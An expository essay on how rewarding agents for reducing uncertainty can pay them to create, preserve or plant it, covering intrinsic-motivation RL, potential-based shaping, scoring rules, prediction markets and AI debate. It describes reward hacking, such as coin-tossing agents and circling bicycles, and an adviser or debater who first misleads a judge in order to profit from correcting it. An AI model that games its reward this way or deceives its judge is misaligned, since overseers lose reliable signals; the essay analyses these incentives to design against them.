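# When Paying an Agent to Reduce Uncertainty Leads It to Create Uncertainty

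## What it means to pay for reduced uncertainty

Rewarding an agent for reducing uncertainty can give it a reason to create more. Suppose an agent earns one bit of reward each time it learns how a coin landed, and is free to toss the coin again. It will keep tossing the coin and looking at the result for as long as it is allowed to. Each look removes a bit of uncertainty, so the agent is doing what it is rewarded for. But the agent created that uncertainty by tossing the coin, and nobody needed to know how it landed.

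Similar incentives can arise wherever someone rewards learning, persuasion or prediction, including in AI training, debates before a judge, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. How harmful they are depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the reward scheme also penalizes increases in uncertainty, whose uncertainty counts, and what that uncertainty is about. Answering these questions requires a few measures from information theory and statistics.

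### Measures of uncertainty and learning

*Surprise* is the negative logarithm, −log₂ p, of the probability p that somebody assigned to an event before it happened. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 10% carries 3.32 bits. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, instead uses the term for the relative entropy between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data.

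*Entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, is the average surprise a person expects given their belief. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a settled question has none. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of ten equally likely outcomes, which have about 3.32 bits. Entropy depends on confidence and not on accuracy, so a person who is 90% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question has 0.47 bits whether they are right or wrong.

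*Relative entropy*, D(q||p) = Σ q log₂(q/p), is the average extra surprise of someone who believes p when q is true. If the chance of rain is 90% and a forecaster says 50%, the forecaster's average extra surprise is 0.53 bits. The measure is never negative, and it isn't symmetrical. If the chance is 50% and the forecaster says 90%, the average extra surprise is 0.74 bits.

*Information gain* is how far an observation changes a belief, and the literature has two formulas for it. One is the relative entropy from the old belief to the new, D(new||old), and the other is the fall in entropy, H(old) − H(new). Their results can differ even in sign. Suppose a mechanic is 90% sure that an engine is sound, and runs a test that always trips on a faulty engine and also trips on one sound engine in nine. If the test trips, which has a 20% chance, the mechanic's confidence drops to 50%. Entropy rises,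 so the fall in entropy is −0.53 bits, while the relative entropy is 0.74 bits. If the test doesn't trip, the mechanic becomes certain that the engine is sound, the fall in entropy is 0.47 bits, and the relative entropy is 0.15 bits.

Averaged over both results, each formula gives 0.27 bits. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show that the expected fall in entropy equals the expected relative entropy for every possible source of news. In *A Note About Negative Information* (2021), the psychologist Todd Gureckis works through the confusion that the two meanings cause, quoting the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 remark that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less sure than before. Gureckis adds that the average has to use the learner's own prior probabilities. When those are badly wrong, real observations can raise entropy even on average.

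The choice of formula matters when payment follows each observation. Suppose the mechanic's belief goes from 90% to 50% and then back to 90%. Payment by relative entropy totals 0.74 + 0.53 = 1.27 bits, even though the belief ends where it started. A *signed payment*, which rewards falls in entropy and charges equally for rises, totals zero. A *one-sided payment*, which rewards falls and ignores rises, totals 0.53 bits. A careful reasoner can't plan such a reversal in their own beliefs, because the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow is the belief they hold today, but someone who knows more can plan it for them.

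*Learning progress* measures how much an agent's predictions improve over time. It is the error on a prediction before an update minus the error on the same prediction afterward. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, progress is 0.2. If the error then stays at 0.3, progress is zero, even though much of the error remains.

### What learning can remove

Some unpredictability remains however much an agent learns. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, or more plainly, *irreducible randomness*. For example, if someone draws a coin without looking from a bag containing one fair coin and one two-headed coin, the chance of tossing heads is 75%, so the result has 0.81 bits of entropy. Knowing which coin was drawn would reduce this to 0.5 bits on average, because a toss of the fair coin has one bit of entropy and a toss of the two-headed coin has none. Those 0.5 bits are irreducible. The other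 0.31 bits come from not knowing which coin was drawn, and repeated tosses of that coin would remove them.

Researchers who build exploring agents want to reward them only for reducing uncertainty that comes from ignorance, not noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats information gain as an appealing candidate for this reason. Belikov explains that, in practice, an agent facing a noise source has high prediction error but little information gain, while in an unexplored part of a map both are high.

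Separating irreducible randomness from ignorance is less of a safeguard than it looks. Before a fair coin is tossed, the result is irreducibly random. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is a fact that the agent doesn't know but could learn by looking. An agent rewarded for learning *which coin* came out of the bag can gain at most one bit on average, however often it tosses. An agent rewarded for learning *how the latest toss came out* can gain another bit after every toss of a fair coin. Belikov makes the same point with a die, which gives this second kind of agent ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats per throw, and calls the resulting behaviour "camping on a toy". Both kinds of reward exist. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) lists agents that seek information about the hidden state of the world separately from agents that seek information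 about the parameters of their own model.

### Rewards and scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a number, the *reward*, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected total, usually discounting later rewards. The designer decides how to compute the reward. An *intrinsic reward* depends on the agent's own predictions or beliefs and not on success at a task. Designers mostly combine it with the task reward in a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, according to *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022). Information gain is a common choice for the intrinsic part, according to *MaxInfoRL* (2024).

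The HORIZON agent in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty as it plays a series of matches. At each step, it gets a bonus proportional to the fall in entropy of its beliefs about the game's relics and hidden parameters. If entropy rises, the bonus is negative. The weights on the bonus shrink from match to match, so that the agent explores early and later uses what it knows.

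Forecasters face a different kind of formula, a *scoring rule*, which turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Some natural-looking rules reward lying. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with 70% probability, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Her score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs, so her expected score is 0.54 if she reports her true beliefs and 0.7 if she claims a 100% chance of sun.

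Under a *proper scoring rule*, an honest forecast has the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls the rule *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are the most common strictly proper rules in practice. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) writes both as penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of the event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21; reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. The logarithmic score is −log q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so a more surprising outcome brings a larger penalty. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses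 the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score connects forecasting to the measures above. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is the entropy of their belief, and a forecaster who reports p while believing q expects an additional penalty of D(q||p). Brier was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel recount, and the search succeeded, but only for the choice of what to report. Honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the forecaster cannot influence the event and has no later forecast that would benefit from misleading people now.

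### Who earns, from whom, and for what

A curious agent's training algorithm gives it an intrinsic reward for finding things out. No outside party checks whether the discovery was worth having. The reward is measured from the agent's own beliefs, and the agent's actions influence what there is to learn.

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising capable systems. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a *judge*, who may be a person or a model, decides between them. The judge's belief determines the debaters' reward. Usually the winner gets the reward, but a designer could also reward each debater at each step for moving the judge towards the right answer.

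Organisers of forecasting tournaments reward accurate probabilities with points, prize money or reputation. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores on different sets of questions mixes up skill with how predictable the questions were, so a ranking is fair only if everyone answers the same questions.

In some prediction markets, the sponsor funds an automated market maker, a program that always quotes traders a price. Under a market scoring rule, each trader earns the amount by which their trade improves the price's score, so the sponsor is in effect buying information one trade at a time.

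"Market making" is also the name of a proposal for training AI. One model predicts what a person will eventually conclude about a question, and a second model is rewarded for presenting information that shifts the prediction. This resembles paying for changes in a belief, but it involves no money and doesn't require an outside event to settle the question.

### Creating, preserving and planting

An agent can respond to these payments with three quite different behaviours.

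An agent rewarded for information gain can create uncertainty, as the coin-tosser does. *Information is Power* (2021), which compares several intrinsic rewards, describes how this might happen in richer worlds. The agent may set off chaotic events whose outcomes it only partly understands. It then gains more information than it would have by standing still, but also becomes less certain.

An agent paid to reduce uncertainty can also preserve uncertainty that it could have ended. A technician who earns a fee for each reading of an erratic gauge has a reason not to repair it. An adviser's fee can have the same effect even when there is only one fixed question. Suppose an adviser knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, the client starts at 50%, and the fee is the distance the client's probability moves. Telling the client the answer outright moves it by 0.5. Giving a hint that is right three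 times in four, and then the answer, moves it by 0.625 on average. If the fee is relative entropy instead, both routes pay one bit on average. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the only payment schemes that never reward delay are those that match the value of information in some decision problem. This class includes relative entropy but not plain distance. Even these schemes would leave the technician with a reason not to repair the gauge, because an erratic gauge keeps producing new questions.

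An agent can also *plant* a false belief in order to correct it later. Suppose an adviser is paid for each fall in a judge's surprise at the right answer, and the judge initially gives that answer a 50% probability. Persuading the judge to move directly to 99% earns 0.99 bits. An adviser who first talks the judge down to 10% and then up to 99% earns 3.31 bits for the second step. A one-sided payment, which ignores increases in surprise, lets the adviser keep all 3.31 bits. A signed payment deducts 2.32 bits for the first step, leaving 0.99. Paying for reductions in the judge's entropy would be worse than either, because the move from 50% to 10% lowers entropy and would also earn a fee. Traders can try something similar by *bluffing*, which means trading against their own information and then profiting from the errors of those who followed them.

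### A test for manufactured uncertainty

Plenty of badly designed rewards produce odd behaviour around uncertainty without belonging here. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The more uncertainty the agent removes, the more it earns.
2. The agent can affect that uncertainty, beyond just observing it.
3. Its behaviour leaves more uncertainty or error than there would have been without the payment.

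The coin-tosser is a harmless example of an agent that creates uncertainty because it is paid to reduce it. Without the payment, it would have left the coin alone, and anyone who knew which side was up would still know.

*Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses which sensors to read in a shopping mall in order to locate a person. Its reward is the expected fall in the entropy of its belief about where the person is. The agent fails the second condition because it cannot make the person wander, but it might meet that condition if it also controlled the doors.

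The first condition separates payment for *removing* uncertainty from payment for *having* little of it, and the two can reward opposite behaviour. A forecaster who can influence the event and is paid by an ordinary proper score earns most when the event is easy to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) includes an example in which such a forecaster steers towards problems with lower entropy. This is *outcome manipulation*, which means changing the event, or the record that settles it, to profit from the forecast. It can do real harm, but here it makes the world more predictable. It becomes a way of manufacturing uncertainty only where pay depends on improvement over an earlier, worse forecast, because the forecaster can then earn more from a hard question or a misled crowd.

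Noise-watching fails the third condition. Agents rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a source of random signals, such as a television showing static, because their error there never falls. This wastes the agent's time, but it doesn't make the static any more random than it already was. Belikov notes that learning progress, unlike prediction error, does not reward staring at noise. But an agent that earns a bit for each coin it uncovers learns something true every time, so it needs a different remedy.

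## When payments for learning can be collected without limit

The coin-tosser can toss the coin or look at it. If it knows which side is up, tossing raises its entropy from 0 to 1 bit, and looking brings it back to 0. A one-sided payment deducts nothing for the toss and gives one bit of reward for the look, so the agent earns a bit every two steps for as long as it runs. After a thousand rounds it has earned a thousand bits of reward, but it still knows only which side of one coin is up.

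Under a signed payment, the toss costs one bit and the look earns it back. The same cancellation happens over any sequence of actions. If H₀ is the agent's entropy at the start and H_T its entropy after T steps, the payments add up to

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T.

The intermediate entropies cancel, making this a *telescoping* sum, so the total payment is the starting entropy, H₀, minus the final entropy. Entropy can't fall below zero, so no plan can earn the agent more than H₀, which is one bit if it hasn't seen the coin and zero if it already knows how the coin lies. The sum telescopes no matter whose belief the payment tracks, including a judge's belief in a debate, and it also telescopes for a language model that earns a reward at each turn.

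The one-sided version of this problem appeared in a 1998 reinforcement learning experiment, with distance in place of entropy. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

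### Where the measurement starts

A designer can create a one-sided payment by accident. The obvious way to measure what an agent learned from an observation is to compare its beliefs immediately before and after. This comparison leaves out any uncertainty that the agent's own action added just before the observation.

*Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) defines information gain this way for robots that explore. At each step the robot moves, which makes it less certain where it is, and then takes a sensor reading, which makes it more certain. Its gain is the entropy after the move minus the average entropy after the reading. Satsangi and colleagues instead start from the belief the agent held before it acted, so any uncertainty the action adds reduces the agent's gain.

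Lauri and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot whose position is uncertain by n bits. A fast, risky motion would raise this to n + m bits and a slow, safe one to n + h bits, where h is smaller than m. The sensor then supplies k bits in either case. They conclude that information gain favors the risky motion, but by their own definition both motions gain exactly k bits, so the robot should be indifferent. Indifference is still a problem, because the fast motion leaves the robot m − h bits more uncertain than the slow one.

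The robot actually prefers risk when a reading earns it more the more lost it is, which is usually the case. Suppose the position and sensor errors are both normally distributed, and the sensor's error has a variance of 1. After a careful move that leaves the position with a variance of 3, a reading earns ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit and reduces the variance to 0.75. After a reckless move that leaves a variance of 15, a reading earns 2 bits and reduces the variance to about 0.94. The reckless move earns twice as much but leaves the robot less sure of where it is.

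Belikov's die, which yields 1.79 nats a throw, works for the same reason. The formula compares the agent's beliefs just before and just after it sees the result, both after the roll.

Lauri and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the robot, at each step, its task reward minus a weight times its current entropy. A coin-tosser would then lose reward at every step that the coin lay unseen, so it would leave the coin alone. It would also have a reason to stay where nothing happens, and some curious agents do stay in empty rooms.

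### Payment by relative entropy

Relative entropy is never negative, so paying for it at each step is always one-sided, wherever the measurement starts. This is why the mechanic earned something for losing confidence in the engine and more for regaining it.

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows how quickly this adds up by simulating a learner that estimated the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 random draws. The true probabilities were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the learner started with a fairly firm belief that all three outcomes were about equally likely. The running total of its step-by-step gains rose throughout. Its net gain, measured as the relative entropy from its first belief to its current one, went up and down because some draws pulled the estimate back towards where it had started. By the end, the two figures were far apart. Ordinary sampling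 noise was enough to separate them, without any attempt to exploit the formula.

They also prove that the two totals are equal *on average* when possible worlds are weighted by the learner's prior probabilities. A learner can therefore collect more than its net gain by luck, but it can't plan to do so if the question is fixed and the learner's model is right.

A designer can use relative entropy safely by measuring it from a fixed reference point. The designer pays for increases in the distance from the *first* belief and charges for decreases, rather than paying for the distance between each belief and the next. These payments telescope, so the total depends only on the first and last beliefs. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the total is identical to the signed payment for entropy.

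### Why a fixed question runs out

Suppose an agent is rewarded for information about something settled before it begins, such as which coin was drawn from a bag. On average, the agent's total gain equals its starting entropy minus its remaining entropy, so it can't exceed the starting entropy, even under a one-sided payment by relative entropy. This is why the limit for the two-coin bag is one bit.

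The total reward for learning can be unlimited when the unknown is a continuous quantity. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The expected total reward grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so it has no ceiling, but each doubling of the number of tosses adds only roughly the same small amount. Discounting later rewards would normally make such a total finite. Sun and colleagues construct a world where it doesn't, because the number of available slot machines, and the number of possible outcomes on each new machine, grow fast enough to outweigh any discount. They conclude that a curious agent's goal makes sense only if the world's information content, or the speed at which it grows, has a limit.

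The argument for a ceiling assumes that the agent can't change the quantity, doesn't forget what it learned, and has a correct model of how its observations come about. If any of these assumptions fails, there is no longer a ceiling.

An agent that tosses coins can keep adding to the uncertainty it is paid to reduce, so the ceiling does not limit its payments in practice. The ceiling still holds formally if we imagine the results of all future tosses already written on a hidden list, because the list is then fixed in advance. But a list of a million tosses holds a million bits, and the agent decides how far down to read.

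Forgetting has the same effect, even when nothing is tossed. Suppose an agent wants to know the positions of two switches but can remember only one. It looks at the first switch and earns a bit, then looks at the second, earns another bit, and forgets the first. It can keep alternating forever, earning a bit each time, although the switches never move and hold only two bits in total. A signed payment on the agent's whole belief would stop this after the first look, because the agent would then forget one bit for every bit it learned.

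The least obvious case is an agent with a wrong model. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes, and the agent believes that a lamp points to the right box nine times in ten, but the lamp actually flickers at random. The first flicker moves the agent from 50% to 90% confidence, and if the next one points the other way, the agent returns to 50%. These are the mechanic's two steps in reverse order, so they also earn 1.27 bits of relative entropy, although the agent started with only one bit of uncertainty and has learned nothing. As the flickering continues, the agent's confidence drifts up and down and keeps returning to 50%. Its total earnings therefore grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of flickers, even though under its own model the expected total is at most one bit.

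A signed entropy payment keeps the total from exceeding the starting entropy in all these cases, but only if it counts every change in the agent's uncertainty. If the designer compares beliefs only immediately before and after each look, the agent loses no payment for forgetting between looks. A signed payment also does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true, since the agent watching the lamp can still earn its one bit by becoming certain of the wrong box.

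### Discounting and potential-based shaping

Most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards, multiplying a reward's value by a factor γ, say 0.9, for each step of delay. The loss and gain then no longer cancel exactly. An agent that tosses the coin loses 1 immediately and gains 1 when it looks at it one step later, but that gain is worth only 0.9 at the time of the toss. Each round is therefore a net loss of 0.1.

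That sounds like a useful extra deterrent, but it amounts to a tax on uncertainty of every kind. Over an endless run, the discounted payments add up to

H₀ − (1 − γ)(H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …).

The agent in effect incurs a penalty of 1 − γ per step for each bit it hasn't yet resolved. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, this is the same as a reward for low entropy, so it gives the agent the same incentive to avoid anything uncertain.

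Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that cancels exactly. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

γφ(s′) − φ(s).

For the coin, let the potential be minus the entropy. The toss takes the potential from 0 to −1, giving a reward of −γ. The look takes it from −1 back to 0, giving a reward of 1. Because the look comes one step later, its reward is discounted to γ at the time of the toss, so the round totals zero whatever the discount. Over an endless run, everything cancels except the starting entropy H₀, which is the same whatever the agent does and so doesn't change which behaviour is best.

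Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes the optimal behaviour. They also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure any other kind of addition will leave it unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it either. They traced several well-known "bugs" in reward design to rewards that lack this form.

Their theorem applies to agents that can see the full state of the world. Entropy depends on what the agent knows, so the theorem has to be extended to cover it. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which studies how a searcher should follow a smell to its source, uses the same argument for an agent that acts on beliefs about a hidden state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, go further and treat the agent's entire history of observations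 as part of the state. A reward for reducing entropy then fits the formula, with minus the entropy as the potential and no discounting. They prove that only extra rewards that fit the formula guarantee that the best way to learn with them is also the best way to learn without them.

In one experiment, Lidayan and colleagues compared the two ways of rewarding the same behavior. A training algorithm had to find a good strategy for a game with ten pulls and two levers, one that won 10% of the time and one that won 90% of the time. To discourage excessive exploration, they rewarded pulls of whichever lever had produced the first win. When they gave the number of these pulls directly as extra reward, the learned strategy kept pulling the bad lever whenever it had won first. When they used the same number as a potential, training reached the best strategy, and did so sooner than with no extra reward.

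Because of this neutrality, an agent whose only reward is the potential-based payment has no reason to learn anything in an endless run, since every behaviour earns the same H₀. The payment can help an agent reach a task reward sooner, but it can't replace one. If the run instead ends after a fixed number of steps T, a term of −γ^T·H_T is left over, which gives the agent a reason to finish with as little uncertainty as possible.

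### What signed payments discourage

Deducting reward when uncertainty increases can also penalise an agent for opening a door onto something unknown. The severity of this problem depends on what the agent believed before it opened the door.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a door leads to an empty cupboard, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it leads to a storeroom with 1,024 equally likely layouts. Its entropy is 1.47 bits. If it finds the cupboard, its entropy falls to zero and it earns 1.47 bits. If it finds the storeroom, its entropy rises to 10 bits and it loses 8.53. On average it still gains 0.47 bits by opening the door, so an agent that has already allowed for the storeroom has no reason to keep the door shut.

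Many agents have no belief about places they haven't seen. If an agent's map covers only the rooms it has visited, its entropy might be zero before it opens a door to a new room and 10 bits afterwards. It loses 10 bits of reward immediately and earns them back as it explores. If its run ends when it has resolved only 6 bits, it is 4 bits worse off than if it had stayed put. The payment rule treats opening the door like tossing a coin because the agent's entropy rises in both cases, even though the toss creates uncertainty and the door only reveals uncertainty that was already there.

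Lidayan and colleagues found a similar problem in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. Rewarding the car at each step for its distance from the valley floor helped at first, but the car eventually learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn. They suggest this was because the car lost the reward it had gained every time it rolled back.

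Their solution was to reward the car for setting records. They redefined the potential as the furthest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed to reduce the effect of flukes. A record never falls, so the car wasn't penalised for rolling back. It also couldn't keep setting records for ever, because the valley has a finite width. The car learned to reach the goal sooner. They prove that if a potential never falls and has a ceiling, its distortion of behaviour will eventually stay within any margin the designer chooses, because there is almost no reward left to collect.

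Another test of the same idea used an agent with 100 levers, only one of which gave any reward. A bonus for the number of different levers it had tried led the agent to explore more, and it still settled on the right lever. A second agent, which received a bonus for the entropy of its own last ten pulls, also found the right lever but kept switching to others to make its behaviour less predictable.

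Paying only for record lows in entropy would stop the coin-tosser, who could earn the starting entropy only once. It would also remove the penalty for opening the door. But an agent whose entropy has already reached zero can't set a new record, so it would earn nothing for exploring the storeroom. Paying for each new place visited would reward that exploration, as long as the agent can't create new places. Lidayan and colleagues include information gain among the measures that suit their theorem. Strictly, a fall in entropy qualifies only when it sets a record low, since a single surprising observation can raise entropy even when the agent reasons perfectly.

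For agents distracted by noise, they suggest a related rule: pay the agent for the best accuracy its model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases, and replace those cases only between episodes. Watching static can't improve that score indefinitely.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent will be enough, arguing that every information-based reward can be earned by playing with some toy, and that animals don't play all day because they have to eat. Belikov therefore proposes a simulated world where each action uses energy, and an agent that runs low moves more weakly and erratically until it finds food. Belikov seems too pessimistic about the die, since a signed payment makes throwing it worthless without any change to the world. It is also unclear how much hunger would help. Belikov expects the agent to cycle through foraging, playing and returning to base, so the toy would still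 be there after every meal. Erratic movement might even increase the reward of an agent that is paid for information gain about its own position.

### Agents that want only knowledge

Another line of work studies what an agent would do if learning were its only goal and it had unlimited computing power. Orseau proposed the first such agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It is related to AIXI, a theoretical reward-seeking agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. Orseau's agent receives no outside reward and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent's choices eventually become as good as if it had known the true environment from the start.

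Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, describes a version in which every possible environment is a deterministic program. The agent gives each program a prior weight and discards those whose output conflicts with what it observes. It tries to minimize the total weight left at a fixed distance in the future. A discarded program never comes back, so the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same discovery. Its score also has an upper limit, because the remaining weight can't fall below zero.

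A thought experiment tests whether a knowledge-seeking agent would deceive itself. It imagines a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything. An agent that seeks reward would set the box to display the maximum reward, and one that seeks correct predictions would set it to show something predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has much less use for the box because it wrote the program, so the output tells it nothing new about the world behind the box. At best, using the box can rule out every environment that doesn't contain one. To rule out more, the agent has to observe the real world.

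This result is weaker than it may sound. Ring and Orseau present it as a "statement" with supporting arguments, not as a theorem. They claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it might still use it occasionally. The claim also concerns an idealised agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they only expect a real learner to behave similarly. Finally, the argument depends on the box having no source of randomness, because a box with a random generator could show the agent things that the agent couldn't have predicted.

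Randomness is a serious problem for this kind of agent. If every possible environment is a deterministic program, the agent treats the results of a million coin tosses as part of a very long program it hasn't finished reading. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls one version the *entropy-seeking* agent. It tries to maximize the total surprise of its observations, so it gains one bit from every toss of a fair coin, forever. The paper contrasts it with an *information-seeking* agent, which tries to maximize the relative entropy between its old and new beliefs about which environment it is in. The two goals differ when some environments involve chance, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that they are identical if all possible environments are deterministic.

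*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, shows the difference in a small grid world. A square next to the agent's starting point displays random symbols from a large alphabet. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched it constantly. The information-seeking agent ignored it, because the symbols didn't change its beliefs about the world.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduces the information-seeking agent and shows that it avoids traps it could never leave, learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and doesn't treat noise as information. For example, one of its hypotheses is that a coin is fair, and once the agent is convinced of that, it can't learn anything more from tossing the coin.

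These results come from an idealised setting that rules out much of the trouble by assumption. The true environment is fixed and on a countable list, and the agent gives it some weight from the start. The agent can change the state of its world but not the laws it is trying to learn. It also remembers everything and updates its beliefs exactly. A real agent has a limited memory and an approximate model, so it could still be paid for relearning what it forgot, or for following a lamp whose signals mean nothing. Even the ideal agent would have no incentive to check how a coin had landed once it knew the coin was fair, though its owner might need to know.

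## Formal results on forecasters and traders

A trader in a prediction market earns money from changes in a public price, whereas a curious agent is rewarded for changes in its own beliefs. The trader may therefore profit by misleading other traders or by interfering with the event itself. Most of the mathematical work on when this is profitable concerns the market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed so that even a lone trader would have a reason to reveal what they know.

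### How a market scoring rule pays

The sponsor opens the market by posting a probability for each possible outcome. Anyone may then replace the posted probabilities with their own. After the event, each trader receives the score of the probabilities they posted minus the score of the ones they replaced. In the most common version the score is b log r, where r is the probability posted for what actually happened and b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. (Logarithms in this section are natural.)

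With b = $100, a trader who raises the probability of an event from 50% to 80% gains $47 if it happens and loses $92 if it doesn't. In real markets, the trader usually does this by buying shares that pay $1 if the event happens, at a price that rises with each purchase, and the payoffs are the same.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, derive the trader's expected profit from this rule. If a trader believes the probabilities "new" and replaces the probabilities "old" with them, the expected profit is

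Σ newᵢ (b log newᵢ − b log oldᵢ) = b Σ newᵢ log(newᵢ/oldᵢ) = b·D(new||old).

The market therefore pays b dollars for each nat of information gain, measured as relative entropy.

Each trader pays the score owed to the previous trader, so the intermediate payments cancel and the sponsor pays only the closing score minus the opening score. The closing score can't exceed zero, because no probability exceeds 1. If the market opens with n equally likely outcomes, the opening score is −b log n, so the sponsor can lose at most b log n, or about $69 for a yes-or-no question with b = $100.

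This cancellation protects the sponsor but not the other traders. A trader who pushes the price the wrong way and then pushes it back gains nothing if nobody trades in between. If somebody trades in between and trusts the wrong price, the manipulator can profit from their loss.

### Being accurate versus correcting the price

A forecaster paid by the logarithmic score alone, without subtracting the score of an earlier price, expects a penalty equal to the entropy of their belief, so they do best when they are certain of the outcome. A trader expects a profit of b·D(new||old), which is largest when the old price is badly wrong. If both can influence the event, the forecaster has a reason to make it predictable, while the trader has a reason to bring about an outcome that the old price treated as unlikely.

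A trader who can force an event to happen earns about $69 if the market price was 50%, and about $461 if it was 1%. The lone forecaster would get the same perfect score of zero in either case. The sponsor can lose at most $69, so if the market opened at 50%, the traders who moved the price down to 1% lose the remaining $390 or so.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it about, makes both points informally. One passage describes how the machine might favour a grim but reliable future because it is easy to predict. Later, an economist compares the machine to a prediction market and worries about the opposite problem, that anyone who can "shake things up" has a reason to do so, whether by assassinating someone, running their own company into the ground after betting against it, or flooding the streets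 with jelly beans. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a collection of cases inspired by the story, calls the economist's problem "markets for entropy".

The name doesn't quite fit a single market. A trader facing a fixed price earns most by forcing the least expected outcome, which surprises everyone else but involves no randomness. Repetition changes this. Suppose a manager decides every Friday whether to ship a product, and trades on the decision beforehand. If the manager always does the unexpected thing, other traders will learn the habit and the profit will shrink. But if the manager secretly tosses a fair coin, trades on the result and then acts on it, the average profit at a price of p is

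b·[½ log(1/p) + ½ log(1/(1 − p))],

which is never less than b log 2, or $69. The other traders can hold the manager to $69 by keeping the price at 50%, in which case the sponsor pays all of it. The manager is now much like the coin-tosser, creating one bit of uncertainty each week and selling it to the sponsor.

### When honest trading is the best strategy

A trader who can't affect the event but trades twice may still gain by leaving the price wrong for a while and then profiting from the errors that others make before the second trade. Someone who trades only once should post their true belief, since the old price is fixed and subtracting its score doesn't change which report is best.

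Chen and colleagues show that this depends on how the traders' information is related. In one of their examples, a factory makes a batch of products from either good or bad materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Each customer knows only whether their own product broke, and the customers trade in a market on which materials the factory used. Their observations are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if we knew the materials, learning whether one customer's product broke wouldn't help us predict whether another's did.

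The other example is an election, where each voter knows their own vote and the votes together determine the result. The votes are independent of one another, so the voters' information is *unconditionally independent*. If this information is informative about the result, it can't also be conditionally independent given the result. For instance, if two people vote and we learn that the result was a tie, we can infer either vote from the other.

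Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and the market closes. Each trades honestly at their last opportunity, so the closing price reflects everything they both know. This fixes their combined expected profit, so Alice's best opening trade is the one that leaves Bob the least expected profit.

In the factory market, Alice's and Bob's observations partly duplicate each other, so the more she reveals, the less he can add. Bob's expected profit is

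b·[H(Bob's observation | Alice's trade) − H(Bob's observation | the truth)].

Alice can't affect the last term. The other term is smallest when her trade reveals everything she knows, so she trades honestly right away. Chen and colleagues prove that in markets of this type, with any finite number of traders and rounds, the only equilibrium is honest trading. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own. If the market has no last round, honest trading is the only equilibrium that finishes after a finite number of trades.

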